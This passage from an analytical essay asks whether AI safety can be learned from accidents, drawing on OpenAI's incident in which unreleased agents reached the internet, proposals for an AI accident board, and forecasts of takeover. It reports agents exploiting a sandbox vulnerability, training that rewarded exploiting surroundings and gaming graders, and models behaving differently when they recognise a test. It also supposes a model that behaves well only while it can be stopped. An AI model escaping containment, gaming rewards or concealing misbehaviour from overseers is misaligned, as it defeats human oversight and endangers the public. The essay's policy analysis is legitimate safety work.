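Governments have had to ask OpenAI for more information. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to the company and that Alabama's issued a subpoena. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that this duty applies once a model is on the market. It may therefore not cover the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. American air accident investigators, by comparison, also look into crashes of experimental aircraft.

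OpenAI made real changes. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in trial-and-error training or in a test. It is separating its test systems more thoroughly from the internet, and it has set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The investigation found that agents behaved worst on problems that may have been impossible, so the company is also training models to stop and report when they cannot complete a task properly.

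These changes did not prevent another model from reaching the internet in September, so OpenAI, like Waymo, needed a second attempt. The changes also apply only to OpenAI. After an air crash, regulators can order every airline flying the same type of aircraft to make a repair, but nobody has similar power to make Google or Anthropic adopt OpenAI's new rules.

Barkett and colleagues want an AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, America's independent accident investigator. It would be funded independently of the companies it examined, would not need their cooperation to get access, and would publish its findings. They admit that it would face a serious difficulty because expertise in the most advanced models accumulates inside the companies that build them. A new board would have to hire or borrow people from those companies, and either would raise doubts about its independence.

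### Can rivals share what they learn?

Barkett and colleagues also propose anonymous, no-fault incident reports like those pilots send to NASA. AI companies could use them too, since a weakness in one developer's test environment may well exist in another's.

Fear of competition law could make AI companies reluctant to talk to one another. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

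Altman is probably right about the simplest kind of sharing. Competition law mainly stops rivals from agreeing to fix prices or restrict what they sell, and a developer that warns others about a faulty sandbox is doing neither. OpenAI told the software company JFrog about a vulnerability that OpenAI's agents had exploited, which is ordinary practice in computer security. Developers would take a greater legal risk if they agreed not to release new models until all of them had fixed a fault, but safety might require such an agreement after a bad enough accident.

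When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption, most who answered opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be an easy improvement. If officials said plainly that companies may exchange incident reports, cautious lawyers would have less reason to forbid it.

Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. When METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence because it might have helped rivals. Anonymity would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, of whom there are many thousands. With only a handful of frontier developers, readers could often guess whose model an anonymous report described.

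### Counting only the successes

Even perfect sharing would help only if AI is the kind of technology that people can make safe by trial and error. LeCun cites turbojets as evidence that it is, and other optimists add railways and printing presses, which people also feared. But these examples include only technologies that people kept. They leave out hydrogen airships, which carried passengers until a series of disasters ended the business.

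This mistake is called survivorship bias. Suppose people had feared 20 new technologies, of which 12 became safe and eight proved so dangerous that everyone gave them up. Someone who looks only at the technologies still in use will conclude that the fears were always groundless, although 40% of them were justified. A technology that destroyed civilisation would also be missing from the list, because nobody would be left to record it.

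Giving up airships was itself a way of learning, and it worked because operators could ground every airship and passengers had other ways to travel. But a developer can't recall a model's parameters after publishing them. Learning can also be slow. Builders used asbestos for decades before governments banned it, partly because the people who breathed it in usually fell ill long afterwards.

This objection applies less to Narayanan and Kapoor than to LeCun, because they explain why adoption is slow instead of only listing successes. *AI is not normal technology* disputes a different step, from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI resembles earlier technologies. Electricity also spread gradually, but generators did not look for ways around their operators' controls, as AI systems might.

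### Accidents too large to learn from

Airliners became safe over the course of 645 fatal jet accidents. Society could bear each of those losses, and investigators could study the wreckage. If a single AI accident might kill millions of people, nobody can plan to learn from a long series of such accidents. Developers would have to learn nearly everything from smaller accidents and near misses.

Whether AI companies can learn in time depends on whether small failures have the same causes as large ones. The July incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", had fairly general causes: weak isolation, unmonitored tests, and training that had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. These weaknesses could also contribute to a much worse accident, so correcting them is valuable even if the next accident looks different.

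Other dangers may give no useful warning. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could do most of its harm the first time. A model that behaved well only while people could stop it would have a clean safety record until they no longer could. No one has shown that any current model would do this deliberately. But models already behave differently in some tests when they recognise that they are being tested, so a long period without accidents is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for an aircraft.

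Organisations can also explain away a near miss, as Sagan found with nuclear weapons. OpenAI did not do this in August, when it slowed its work at considerable cost. It came closer in June, when its staff saw the alert and let the test continue.

### AI that speeds up its own development

In the Hugging Face case, 13 weeks passed between the first sign of trouble on 26 May and the published explanation on 26 August. At Anthropic's recent pace of a new leading model every ten weeks, a developer would release 1.3 models in that time. If AI tools halved the interval between models but the explanation still took 13 weeks, the developer would release 2.6, and the explanation would describe a model more than two versions old. This is only an illustration, since it combines one company's accident with another's release schedule, and successive versions may differ very little. But it shows why learning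 that is fast by aviation's standards could still be too slow.

AI can speed up learning too, as Anthropic's search of its transcripts for earlier break-ins showed, but people still have to agree on what went wrong, test the fix, and pass a law if one is needed. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because organisations and institutions adapt slowly. But regulators and safety departments are institutions too. If they adapt as slowly as the others, they will hold back AI where its use depends on them, as in hospitals, but they will also be slow to control what happens inside AI companies.

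Those companies expect the work to accelerate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that AI research was on its way to full automation. In a passage quoted in akiranin's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, he estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic has acknowledged that this could make people more likely to lose control of AI.

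In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He is concerned that training rewards models more for high scores than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. OpenAI's investigation found something similar on a smaller scale, which supports his account of the problem but is little evidence of whether or when a takeover would follow.

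Others expect it to take longer. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. These forecasts are for slightly different events from Christiano's, and the survey predates the summer's incidents.

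At aviation's historical pace, three years of learning would reduce the risk per use by about a fifth, and the 14 years to Erdil's median date would reduce it by a little over 60%. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself past every human expert before 2029. A company that accepted the slower forecast would therefore still have to prepare for the faster one, and it could not do that by waiting to learn from accidents.
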